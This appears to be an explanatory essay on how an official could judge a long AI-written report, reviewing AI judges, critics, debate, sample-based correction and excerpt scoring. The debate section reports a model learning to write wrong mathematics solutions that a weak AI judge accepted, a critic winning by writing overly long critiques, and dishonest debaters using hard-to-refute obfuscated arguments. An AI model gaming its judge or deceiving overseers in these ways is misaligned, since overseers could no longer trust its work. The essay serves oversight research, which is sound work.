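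One reason may be that models usually write short replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of findings when it received a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it received the document in segments. In a large collection of chats, 99% of replies were under 516 tokens, too short to list every error in a long text.

Domhan and Zhu most widely recommend showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time. On the five-document bundles, this raised the share of system pairs that DeepSeek V3 ranked correctly from 72.6% to 86.6%, but increased the evaluation time from 46 minutes to 156. The official could have an AI judge assess the water report page by page with the full text in view. But as Domhan and Zhu point out, the method can't penalise the omission of a whole sentence, because it only asks about sentences that are there.

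An older experiment suggested that a judge might do better without the full text. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores for summaries of scientific papers, government reports and stories with people's scores. When GPT-4 rated the consistency of government report summaries, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.33 with the full report and 0.60 with about 1,000 tokens of extracted sentences, at half the cost. The best extraction method beat the full document in all six comparisons. This exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best method after seeing the results, and two of the comparisons used only 40 summaries each.

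The experiment also doesn't show that a judge can assess a work from excerpts of it, because the extracts came from the source document and GPT-4 still read the whole summary it was judging. The most reliable method picked source sentences that shared words with the summary, so it found evidence about what the summary included but could easily miss what the summary left out. Taking the opening of the source worked less well, especially for government reports, where the important information was spread throughout.

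Wu and colleagues think extracts helped because GPT-4 tended to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. Current models may do this less, but *To Jev or Not to Jev* still recommends finding the relevant passages before giving a long text to a small judge.

### AI critics that point to suspected faults

The official can't tell from a score of 8.85 what to check. An AI critic would point to the false $41 million figure on page 212, and the official could check it against the contractor's quotation in minutes, much less time than it would take to find the error.

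Earlier experiments support this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The AI critics also reported some problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise.

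Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge is a weaker AI system. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. In some trials, a second copy of the strong model then acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge could see the problem and the answer throughout and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

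In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points (7 in one pairing with a simpler prompt). The score was the unweighted average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The judge improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and the share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Good critiques gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

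In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing whether a critic finds faults the judge would miss, and whether the judge checks what it says, before relying on it.

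The official can look up each suspected fault but has no such test for the pages the critic doesn't flag, so the lack of a flag is harder to interpret. A critic that rarely raises false alarms may still miss most faults, as with Anthropic's automated code reviewer.

### Why AI assistance may not improve human judgment

People may also defer to an AI system instead of checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer hard questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 answered about 75% of these questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They gave an answer, talked to GPT-4 and answered again. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers.

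In a follow-up experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. GPT-4 also gave one group a structured guide to checking its claims.

Neither form of assistance gave an overall advantage, but reading arguments for both sides helped when GPT-4 was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. In the follow-up, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. An official who spends an hour looking into an AI judge's favourable verdict might likewise become more confident in it without learning whether it is right.

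These results conflict with a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people did well partly by answering themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This works only as long as people have knowledge the model lacks, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. The official may still have such knowledge about local matters, like which streets flooded last year.

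### Debate and the image experiment

Debate has AI systems argue against each other so that the judge doesn't have to trust either. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

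If that is true, a judge can settle a question about a long work after reading very little of it. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the costs in the water report add up to $400 million, and her opponent, Bob, disagrees. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the report. If her total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After at most nine rounds they are arguing about one page, and the official adds up the costs on it. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle an argument about how many prime numbers are below some limit.

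They express the general case in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge who can only carry out reasonably short (polynomial-time) checks. Alice is right about a question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge approves. A judge who hears only Alice can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and is thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes.

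"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of its ink. In each debate, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a false one. Both could see the whole image, and they took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not misreport. The judge then chose between the two digits from the revealed pixels alone.

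| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Opponents choose, liar can change its claim | Opponents choose, liar must keep to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a harder test than it might look. The judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, but Irving and colleagues played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a success only if the honest player won all nine.

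Opposition matters because a liar who chose all six pixels could reveal only the ones that fit the false digit. An official who reads passages picked by the report's author can be misled in the same way. An honest opponent can use its three pixels to show strokes that the false digit doesn't have. Commitment helps because a liar who has claimed an 8 can't switch to a 3 when the revealed pixels don't fit an 8.

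Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have ink. Debate in words doesn't have this limit. If one debater says that the report never considers relining the old pipes, the other can refute this by quoting a single passage. If it can't find one, the official has good reason to believe the claim without reading 300 pages.

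The players debated almost perfectly, because they ran 10,000 simulations against the judge itself before each move. The experiment therefore shows how much well-chosen evidence can help a weak judge, but not whether language models would choose evidence well or whether people would understand their arguments.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Researchers next tried debate on QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of several thousand words, but the first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that showing judges one written argument for each of two answers didn't help them choose correctly. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers add counter-arguments.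 Judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could look at the story. They were right 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% without them, which isn't a significant difference.

However, judges in both conditions saw short extracts that the opposing writers had chosen, and these extracts had improved accuracy in the earlier experiment. So having opponents pick the passages helped, even though their arguments about them added nothing.

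Debate did better when judges couldn't read the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, who could support their claims with verified quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters who could also use verified quotations. Both papers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

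| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the human debates, the quotations revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story, equivalent to about ten pages of the water report. GPT-4 was a worse debater than the humans because it offered little evidence and often repeated quotations. Khan and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it generate 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because no opponent challenged the adviser's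 arguments for wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues found that when human judges got debates wrong, the honest side had used its evidence badly in 46% of cases, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%. Khan and colleagues also found that poorly chosen quotations were the most common problem. They caution that debate depended on verified quotations, because without them the dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

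The official can open any page of the report, like the judges in 2022 who gained nothing from the arguments, but can't read most of it, like the later judges who gained a lot. Debate should therefore help most with points the official doesn't have time to check.

### Newer results for debate

Debate has helped less when the judge already has all the relevant material and lacks only skill. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weak AI judges did little or no better on such tasks after a debate than when they answered alone.

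The results for people are more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote across several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

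AI judges in the same project had mixed results. When not told to hold a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The weakest AI judges may do better if the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having the systems work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges, but debate was better by about 3% with stronger ones.

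Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

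At first, though, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault. A contradiction that runs through several chapters of the water report might be such a fault.

Long arguments cause trouble for honest debaters too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest debater can't give a short rebuttal, perhaps because it knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. A forecast of water demand that rests on 200 plausible assumptions could be such an argument.

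### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

The official can have an AI judge score every claim in the report, then check a random sample of those claims to estimate how wrong the judge is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and it resembles an older technique that auditors call difference estimation.

Let *N* be the number of claims in the report and *n* the number the official checks. For each claim, *f* is 1 if the AI judge marks it false and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the official's own verdict on the same scale. The estimated share of false claims is:

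estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*)

The first term, a sum over every claim, is the judge's answer. The second term corrects that answer by the judge's average error on the sampled claims.

As before, suppose 120 of the water report's 2,400 claims are false. The AI judge marks 80 claims as false, and 60 of them are, so it misses the other 60 false claims and raises 20 false alarms. The official checks 240 claims drawn at random. A typical sample contains six false claims that the judge missed and two of its false alarms, for an average error of (6 − 2)/240, or 1/60 per claim. Over 2,400 claims that comes to 40, and adding it to the judge's 80 gives the correct total of 120.

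The estimate varies from sample to sample. If *s*² is the variance of *y* − *f*, the 95% margin of error for the share is about:

1.96 × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n*]

For the sample alone, *s*² is the variance of *y*.

| AI judge | False claims it finds (of 120) | False alarms | 95% margin on the number of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the official's sample only | – | – | ±63 |
| Mediocre | 60 | 20 | ±52 |
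| Good | 108 | 12 | ±29 |
| Raises too many alarms | 60 | 100 | ±74 |

The mediocre judge helps about as much as checking another 90 claims would. The judge in the last row makes the estimate less precise than one based on the sample alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they match the official's verdicts poorly.

The correction works whatever causes the judge's errors, but only if the sample is random and the official's verdicts are right. The official should include claims that the judge passed, and should decide on each claim before seeing the judge's verdict. If the official sees that verdict first, the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues describe could make *y* match *f* and hide the error the official is trying to measure.

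The method estimates average quality but doesn't find most of the faults. In the example, the mediocre judge misses 60 false claims, and the official's sample typically contains six of them, so the other 54 stay in the report. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how well the judge detects any particular kind of fault. If the judge has flagged six of the 12 false claims in the sample, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

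### When the judge and the author share a blind spot

An AI judge may be most likely to miss the kinds of errors that the author tends to make. If the same model writes and judges the water report, whatever led it to rely on a bad source while writing may lead it to accept that source again while judging. A critic or debater built from the same model may make the same mistake. Debate relies on an opponent that can recognize a false claim, and the image experiment guaranteed this by showing both players the whole image.

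Using a different model helps to some extent. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one small model answer questions and measured how improbable each answer was according to another model. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model rated a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one 73% of the time, on average. The answering model's own uncertainty distinguished them 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A more capable checker wasn't clearly better on this test. One pair of similarly sized models from different developers reached 90%.

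The models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the figures may not apply to large models judging long reports. Even 73% leaves many errors that both models rate as plausible. Different models are also trained on much of the same text. If a wrong figure for the lifespan of iron pipes appears all over the internet, switching to another developer's model may not help.

When a person reads a random sample of pages, the selection doesn't depend on what any AI system flags. Suppose 15 pages of the water report contain errors from a source that every available model treats as reliable, so none of the models flags those pages. An official who spends all five hours on flagged pages will miss these errors. If ten of the 30 pages the official reads are random instead, the chance of reading at least one of the 15 is about 41%, and if all 30 are random, it is 80%. Each random page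 replaces a flagged one, so the right balance depends on how much the official trusts the AI system's selection.

Reading a spoiled page also isn't enough if the official trusts the same source. The official would have to compare the page's figures with independent evidence, such as the city's own records of burst pipes.

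## How closely scores from excerpts match scores from the whole

An official who scores 30 random pages of the water report and gives the whole report that score assumes that the other 270 pages are about as good. This assumption is safer when quality is spread more evenly through the report. For any amount of unevenness, a formula gives how closely the sample's score can be expected to match a score based on all 300 pages, but we need experiments to find out how uneven real works are.

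### The correlation between part and whole

Suppose many cities commission 300-page reports, and each page deserves some score out of 100. A report's true score is the average of its *N* = 300 page scores. Let *V* be the variance of true scores between reports, and *S*² the variance of page scores within a report. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if *V* is 25, true scores typically lie about 5 points from their average.)

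The average of *n* random pages equals the true score plus a sampling error. The variance of that error is:

*E* = (*S*²/*n*)(1 − *n*/*N*)

The first factor shrinks as the official reads more pages. The second accounts for the official never reading the same page twice. It reaches zero when *n* = *N*, because reading every page leaves no sampling error.

Random selection makes the error unrelated to the true score. The variance of the excerpt scores is therefore *V* + *E*, and their covariance with the true scores is just *V*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

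*r* = *V* / √[*V*(*V* + *E*)] = √[*V* / (*V* + (*S*²/*n*)(1 − *n*/*N*))]

If *V* is 25 and *S* is 20, then *E* for 30 pages is (400/30) × 0.9, or 12, and *r* is √(25/37), or 0.82. The table also covers reports that differ less or more in quality.

| Random pages read | Similar reports (*V* = 4) | Moderately different (*V* = 25) | Very different (*V* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
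| 30 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The first ten pages a judge reads improve the estimate of a report's overall score far more than the last ten. When reports differ moderately, scores from a thirtieth of each report have a correlation of 0.63 with scores from the whole, and scores from a third have a correlation of 0.95.

A 30-page sample can give a correlation of 0.50 or 0.94, depending on how much the reports differ in quality. If two reports have true scores of 65 and 75 and the official reads 30 random pages of each, the better one will score higher about 98% of the time. If the true scores are 70 and 72, the better one will score higher only 66% of the time, and reading 100 pages of each raises this to 81%. This matters for AI-written work because reports that one model writes from similar instructions may well be close in quality.

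Excerpt scores can be accurate even when the correlation is low. Thirty pages give a 95% margin of about 7 points either way in all three columns. An official who only needs to know whether a report scores above 50 can be fairly confident that it does after an excerpt score of 70, even if the excerpts are useless for choosing the best of ten similar reports.

The formula also assumes that the official selects pages individually. Suppose each report has 30 chapters of ten pages, and half of the variance within a report comes from differences between chapters. An official who reads three random chapters still reads 30 pages, but the correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.52.

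### The part is also in the whole

Some correlation between an excerpt and the whole is automatic, because the whole includes the excerpt. Imagine that reports have no quality of their own, and every page of every report is an independent draw from the same lottery. Averages of 300 draws still differ slightly, with a variance of *S*²/*N*. Putting this in place of *V* reduces the formula to:

*r* = √(*n*/*N*)

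If the quality of the pages read were unrelated to the quality of the unread pages, scores from a tenth of each report would still correlate at 0.32 with scores from the whole, and scores from half would correlate at 0.71. A correlation between part and whole is therefore evidence of even quality only if it exceeds this baseline. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the excerpt with the rest of the work.

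### Scoring half of a summary

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on written text in *LONGEVAL*, looking for a cheaper way for people to check AI-written summaries. Their survey of 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words found that 73% included no human evaluation of summaries that long. Twenty papers described such evaluation as difficult, slow or expensive.

Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. AI systems wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. For each clause, three freelancers with relevant experience judged whether the source supported it. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that the source supported. The researchers then drew random subsets of these judgments and compared the resulting scores with the full ones.

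Scores based on half of the judgments had a Kendall's tau of between 0.78 and 0.89 with the full scores. (The paper's abstract gives only the 0.89.) The partial scores varied more between annotators, with a standard deviation 30% to 40% higher than when annotators judged every clause. That would raise the average standard deviation from 7.8 points out of 100 to between 10 and 11, still below the 14 points for single overall ratings of each summary. For the biomedical summaries, however, the overall ratings were more consistent than partial scores based on 30% of the clauses or less.

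A tau of 0.78 to 0.89 is high, but some of that agreement is automatic. If scores follow bell curves, the baseline correlation of 0.71 for half a work corresponds to a tau of 0.5. The baseline may be higher here because Krishna and colleagues gave each annotator a different random half. Together, three such halves cover about seven-eighths of the clauses (1 − 0.5³). If the partial score averages all three annotators, as it seems to, and they always agreed, tau would be about 0.67 even if the clauses in a summary had nothing in common. The observed values are higher, so some summaries were more faithful throughout than others. But they show the effect of halving the annotators' work, not of leaving half the text unread.

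The summaries also averaged just over 200 words, less than half a page of the water report. A reader can hold a whole summary of that length in mind, and it has no chapters that could differ in quality. The researchers drew the subsets from complete sets of judgments by people who had seen every clause and usually the whole source, so no one judged only half a summary. Nearly all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source before judging, so judging only half the clauses would save less than half the time. In a related test, annotators without highlighted hints took a median of 116 seconds per clause on the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall.

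Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may not work well on summaries with very few errors. They didn't consider this a serious problem in 2023, because systems then made so many errors. Suppose two summaries have 24 clauses each, one with a single false clause and the other with none. A random sample of 12 clauses will miss the error half the time, and the two summaries will tie. This is another case of the problem of similar reports, and it gets worse as AI systems improve.

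There seems to be no later test of this kind on outputs of thousands of words. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large study of how researchers run human evaluations of long texts, did rely on excerpts in its own work. It covers more papers than its authors could read. For each remaining paper, they gave a language model the abstract, the introduction and any sections that keywords identified as likely to describe a human evaluation. They compared the model's answers with people's on 125 papers, and reported results only for questions on which the model was right more than 75% of the time. This is a sensible check, but it can't separate mistakes caused by missing text from mistakes the model would have made with the whole paper.

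### Short samples of behaviour

Psychologists have studied excerpts for much longer, using recordings of people instead of texts. They call a short excerpt of behaviour, usually under five minutes, a thin slice. Coding a recording by hand is slow, so researchers want to know how little of it they need to code.

*Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) reviews this research and separates two questions. The first is whether a slice represents the full recording, for example whether people who smile a lot in one minute also smile a lot in the other fourteen. The second is whether a slice predicts something outside the recording, such as a patient's satisfaction with a doctor. Only the first question resembles judging a whole report from 30 of its pages.

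The best-known figure comes from *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992). The paper combined 38 results in which judges saw or heard people for less than five minutes. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.39, on average, with outcomes such as whether a person was lying or how supervisors rated a therapist. Ratings based on less than 30 seconds of observation predicted outcomes about as well as those based on four or five minutes.

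This doesn't show that half a minute resembles the full session. A slice and the full recording could predict an outcome equally well without closely resembling each other, because both predict it only moderately. The comparison of lengths is also rough because, as Murphy and Hall point out, the short and long slices came from different studies of different people and outcomes. In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019) compared lengths within the same recordings. One minute predicted outcomes somewhat less well than the full five minutes, but two minutes did nearly as well as the full recording for five of the six behaviours.

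Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and Validity of Nonverbal Thin Slices in Social Interactions*, studied recordings of students getting acquainted, mock and real job interviews, and medical students talking to an actor who played a patient. They cut the recordings into slices of 30 seconds or a minute and measured six behaviours. They correlated each slice with the sum of the other slices, which avoids the automatic correlation between a slice and a total that includes it.

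| Behaviour | Correlation of one slice with the other slices |
|---|---|
| Looking at the other person | Mostly above 0.65 |
| Nodding | Generally above 0.50 |
| Smiling | Generally above 0.50 |
| Touching oneself | Typically above 0.60 in two studies, 0.08 to 0.42 in a third |
| Gesturing | 0.70 or more for the early slices of one study, 0.27 to 0.34 in another |
| Speaking time | Below 0.60, often below 0.50 |

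Even within one short conversation, a slice can represent one property well and another badly. Murphy and colleagues suggest that gaze, nods and smiles are more of a personal habit, while speaking time depends on the other person. By analogy, a report's prose style may be its author's habit and show on every page, while the accuracy of its figures may depend on the source each chapter uses.

The medical students show how misleading the automatic correlation can be. How often they touched themselves in the first minute correlated at only 0.08 with how often they did so in the other two minutes that the researchers coded. Its correlation with the total for all three minutes was 0.48. Someone who saw only the 0.48 might think the first minute was a fair guide to the rest.

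The first slice was also the least representative in three of the four studies when results were averaged over behaviours. Murphy and colleagues suggest that people follow a script at the start of a conversation, and they recommend taking slices from between the first minute and the last. Murphy and Hall cite research on counselling interviews by Klonek and colleagues, who got the best results from slices taken after the first five minutes. Reports have scripted openings too, so if the official can read only one continuous stretch, these results support choosing one from the middle, although nobody has tested this on reports.

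Researchers who want to know how many slices are enough use the Spearman–Brown formula. If two single slices correlate at *ρ* on average, the combined reliability of *n* slices is:

reliability = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher needs three slices of gaze (*ρ* of about 0.60), six of nodding (0.40) or 12 of speaking time (0.25) to reach a reliability of 0.80. For long works, this formula is almost the same as the one for part and whole, except that it gives reliability, which is the square of the correlation. In the example with *V* = 25 and *S* = 20, two random pages of the same report correlate at only about 0.06, so the official would need 64 pages to reach the same reliability.

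No one knows the true value for AI-written reports, but an organization that receives many of them could estimate it by checking ten random pages from each of 50 reports and calculating *V* and *S* from the results. At ten minutes a page, this would take about 83 hours, less than it takes to check two whole reports.

### Longer recordings

In the 2015 paper, Murphy and colleagues caution that none of their interactions lasted longer than about 15 minutes, and that their results may not extend to longer ones. They also measured frequent behaviours, such as smiling, which people did an average of 15 times in five minutes. Rarer behaviours need longer observation, and a false claim in a generally accurate report is more like a rare behaviour than a smile.

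Murphy and Hall describe several tests on recordings of up to about 40 minutes, with mixed results. Hirschmann and colleagues found that ten minutes represented mothers' sensitivity well in interactions with their children lasting over 40 minutes. Caperton and colleagues found that about eight minutes was enough to capture what therapists did in sessions averaging 28 minutes. But James and colleagues found that three minutes of mothers playing with their deaf children did not represent the full 18 minutes, and that using the short segments would have changed their conclusions considerably.

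Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good match. Foster found that ratings of 90-second slices of medical visits correlated at 0.33 to 0.49 with ratings of the full visits, and concluded that the two were not comparable. Murphy and Hall count the same figures as modest support for slices because they are similar to those from other experiments. Both readings are fair, since how close a match is needed depends on how the scores will be used. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means that slice ratings put two random visits in the same order as full-visit ratings 63% of the time. That may be enough to detect a difference between two large groups of doctors, but it is a poor basis for judging a single doctor or report.

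### Short and full lesson observations

Schools have a similar problem when they evaluate teachers. A principal who watches whole lessons can visit fewer classrooms, so researchers have tested whether watching part of a lesson is enough.

The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) summarises an experiment by Ho and Kane in a Florida school district. Principals, assistant principals and experienced teachers watched videos of lessons by 67 teachers and gave more than 3,000 scores, some based on a full lesson and others on only the first 15 minutes. The short observations were about 60% as reliable as the full ones and took a third of the time.

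Reliability here means how far a score reflects the teacher's usual practice rather than the particular lesson or observer. One full lesson scored by the teacher's own administrator had a reliability of 0.51. If a 15-minute observation is 60% as reliable, its reliability is about 0.31. Three such observations by different people would have a combined reliability of about 0.57 by the Spearman–Brown formula, slightly higher than that of one full lesson, for the same 45 minutes of watching.

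The improvement comes mainly from the extra observers. Reliability rose to 0.58 when the same administrator watched a second full lesson, but to 0.67 when another administrator watched it. One full observation plus three short ones by different observers also reached 0.67. For the water report, this suggests that three officials who each check 10 pages may judge it better than one who checks 30, at least if officials differ in strictness as much as those observers did.

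The MET project still recommends one or two full observations, because observers often saw no sign of some aspects of teaching in the first 15 minutes. Adding observers doesn't help if they all watch the same opening. In *Scoring Design Decisions*, McClellan and Holtzman analysed other data from the project and found that scores for the first 30 minutes were strongly related to full-lesson scores on all five scoring systems they tested.

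In such comparisons, a person who has judged the first part of something may not judge the second part afresh. Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014) measured this effect in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*. They randomly assigned eight trained raters to four ways of scoring 141 videos of 40-minute lessons by 47 teachers. Two raters scored each lesson once, at the end. Two scored the first half and then the second, and two scored four ten-minute pieces in order. The last two scored halves in random order, so they usually saw other teachers between the two halves of a lesson.

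| What raters scored | Correlation between halves, seen in order | Correlation between halves, seen in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Instructional support | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Classroom organization | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Raters who saw the halves of a lesson in order rarely changed their scores, which made the lessons look much more even than they did to raters who saw the halves separately. The same could happen to someone who scores each chapter of a report while reading it from start to finish. A good first chapter may raise the scores of the others and make the quality seem even. A team that wants to measure evenness should mix pages from different reports or give them to different readers.

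Even the lower correlations are compatible with a close match between part and whole. If the scores for two halves of a lesson correlate at 0.45, each half's score correlates at about 0.85 with the average of the two. Most of the gap comes from the automatic correlation between a half and an average that includes it.

Mashburn and colleagues also compared the pair of raters who scored whole lessons with the pair who scored random halves. The two pairs ranked teachers similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The agreement is more convincing because the pairs were different people, but the second pair eventually saw both halves of every lesson. The result therefore shows that people can score a long performance in pieces, but not whether they can skip some of them.

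The ten-minute pieces gave the least reliable scores. Raters who used them scored instructional support 0.66 points lower on a seven-point scale than raters who saw whole lessons. That is more than the standard deviation of the whole-lesson scores, 0.58, so a school with a fixed pass mark would have failed many more teachers. The two sets of scores still correlated at 0.79. Mashburn and colleagues suggest that ten minutes may be too short to see a complete exchange between teacher and students. But each method had only two raters, so the two who scored the ten-minute pieces may have been stricter.

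*Effects of observation duration on evaluations of teaching* found a bias in the same direction. Ten experienced evaluators rated 12 music teachers after watching two brief clips of each, and again after watching a full rehearsal. They tended to be more confident and give higher ratings after the full rehearsal, even though the clips showed the teachers successfully changing their students' behaviour. Since everyone watched the clips first, familiarity with the teachers may partly explain the higher ratings. Either way, a pass mark set for full readings may not suit excerpts.

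### Scores of unfinished AI outputs

Evidence from language models comes from attempts to save computing time. One way to get a better answer from a model, called best-of-*N*, is to have it write many answers to the same prompt and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, an AI system that scores other systems' outputs. This wastes computing time because the model finishes every answer but only one is kept.

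*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) presents a method that scores answers while the model is still writing them and stops the ones that look weak. The method relies on the correlation between an answer's partial and final scores, and it runs substantially faster than ordinary best-of-*N*. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to reward models that score each step of a solution. It adds early rejection to beam search, in which a model extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising.

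These methods work only because the beginning of an answer gives some indication of its final score. However, the researchers behind speculative rejection expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt, so it is safe to reject more answers early for some prompts than for others. The formula for part and whole suggests one possible reason. If a prompt is so easy that all the answers are about equally good, *V* is small and a partial score can't rank them, though it also matters little which answer survives.

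The correlation will probably be weaker when an official reads part of a finished report. The same reward model scores both the partial and the final answer, so any bias toward a certain style raises both scores. A similar problem arose with the raters who saw the two halves of a lesson in order. A language model also generates each word based on what it has already written, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an AI system instead drafts chapters separately and then revises them, the first chapter may be a much poorer guide to the last.

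Mistakes in speculative rejection, like those publishers make, do little harm because if the method stops the best of 100 answers, the second best is probably nearly as good. A mistake about the official's water report could do more harm, because there is only one report and the city will act on it.

Speculative rejection could become more accurate if the reward model learned to predict the final score instead of rating the text so far. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* cites recent work on training reward models this way. Similarly, if an organization has found from its records that its AI system's reports typically score 10 points lower in later chapters than in the opening, a reader who has seen only the opening can lower their estimate of the whole report. But someone has to score the later chapters of enough reports to find that pattern first.

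### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have had some people judge excerpts and others judge the same hours-long works in full. The nearest equivalent is a 2005 experiment by Murphy, described by Murphy and Hall. Fifty people took part in 15-minute conversations. One set of judges coded three random minutes of each conversation, and a separate set coded all 15. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single minute correlated at 0.68, on average, with the total for the rest of the conversation. Using separate judges was a strength of the 2005 experiment, because nobody's impression of the excerpt could influence their judgement of the whole. But the judges were counting nods and smiles, which doesn't require understanding what came before, and each full recording lasted only 15 minutes.

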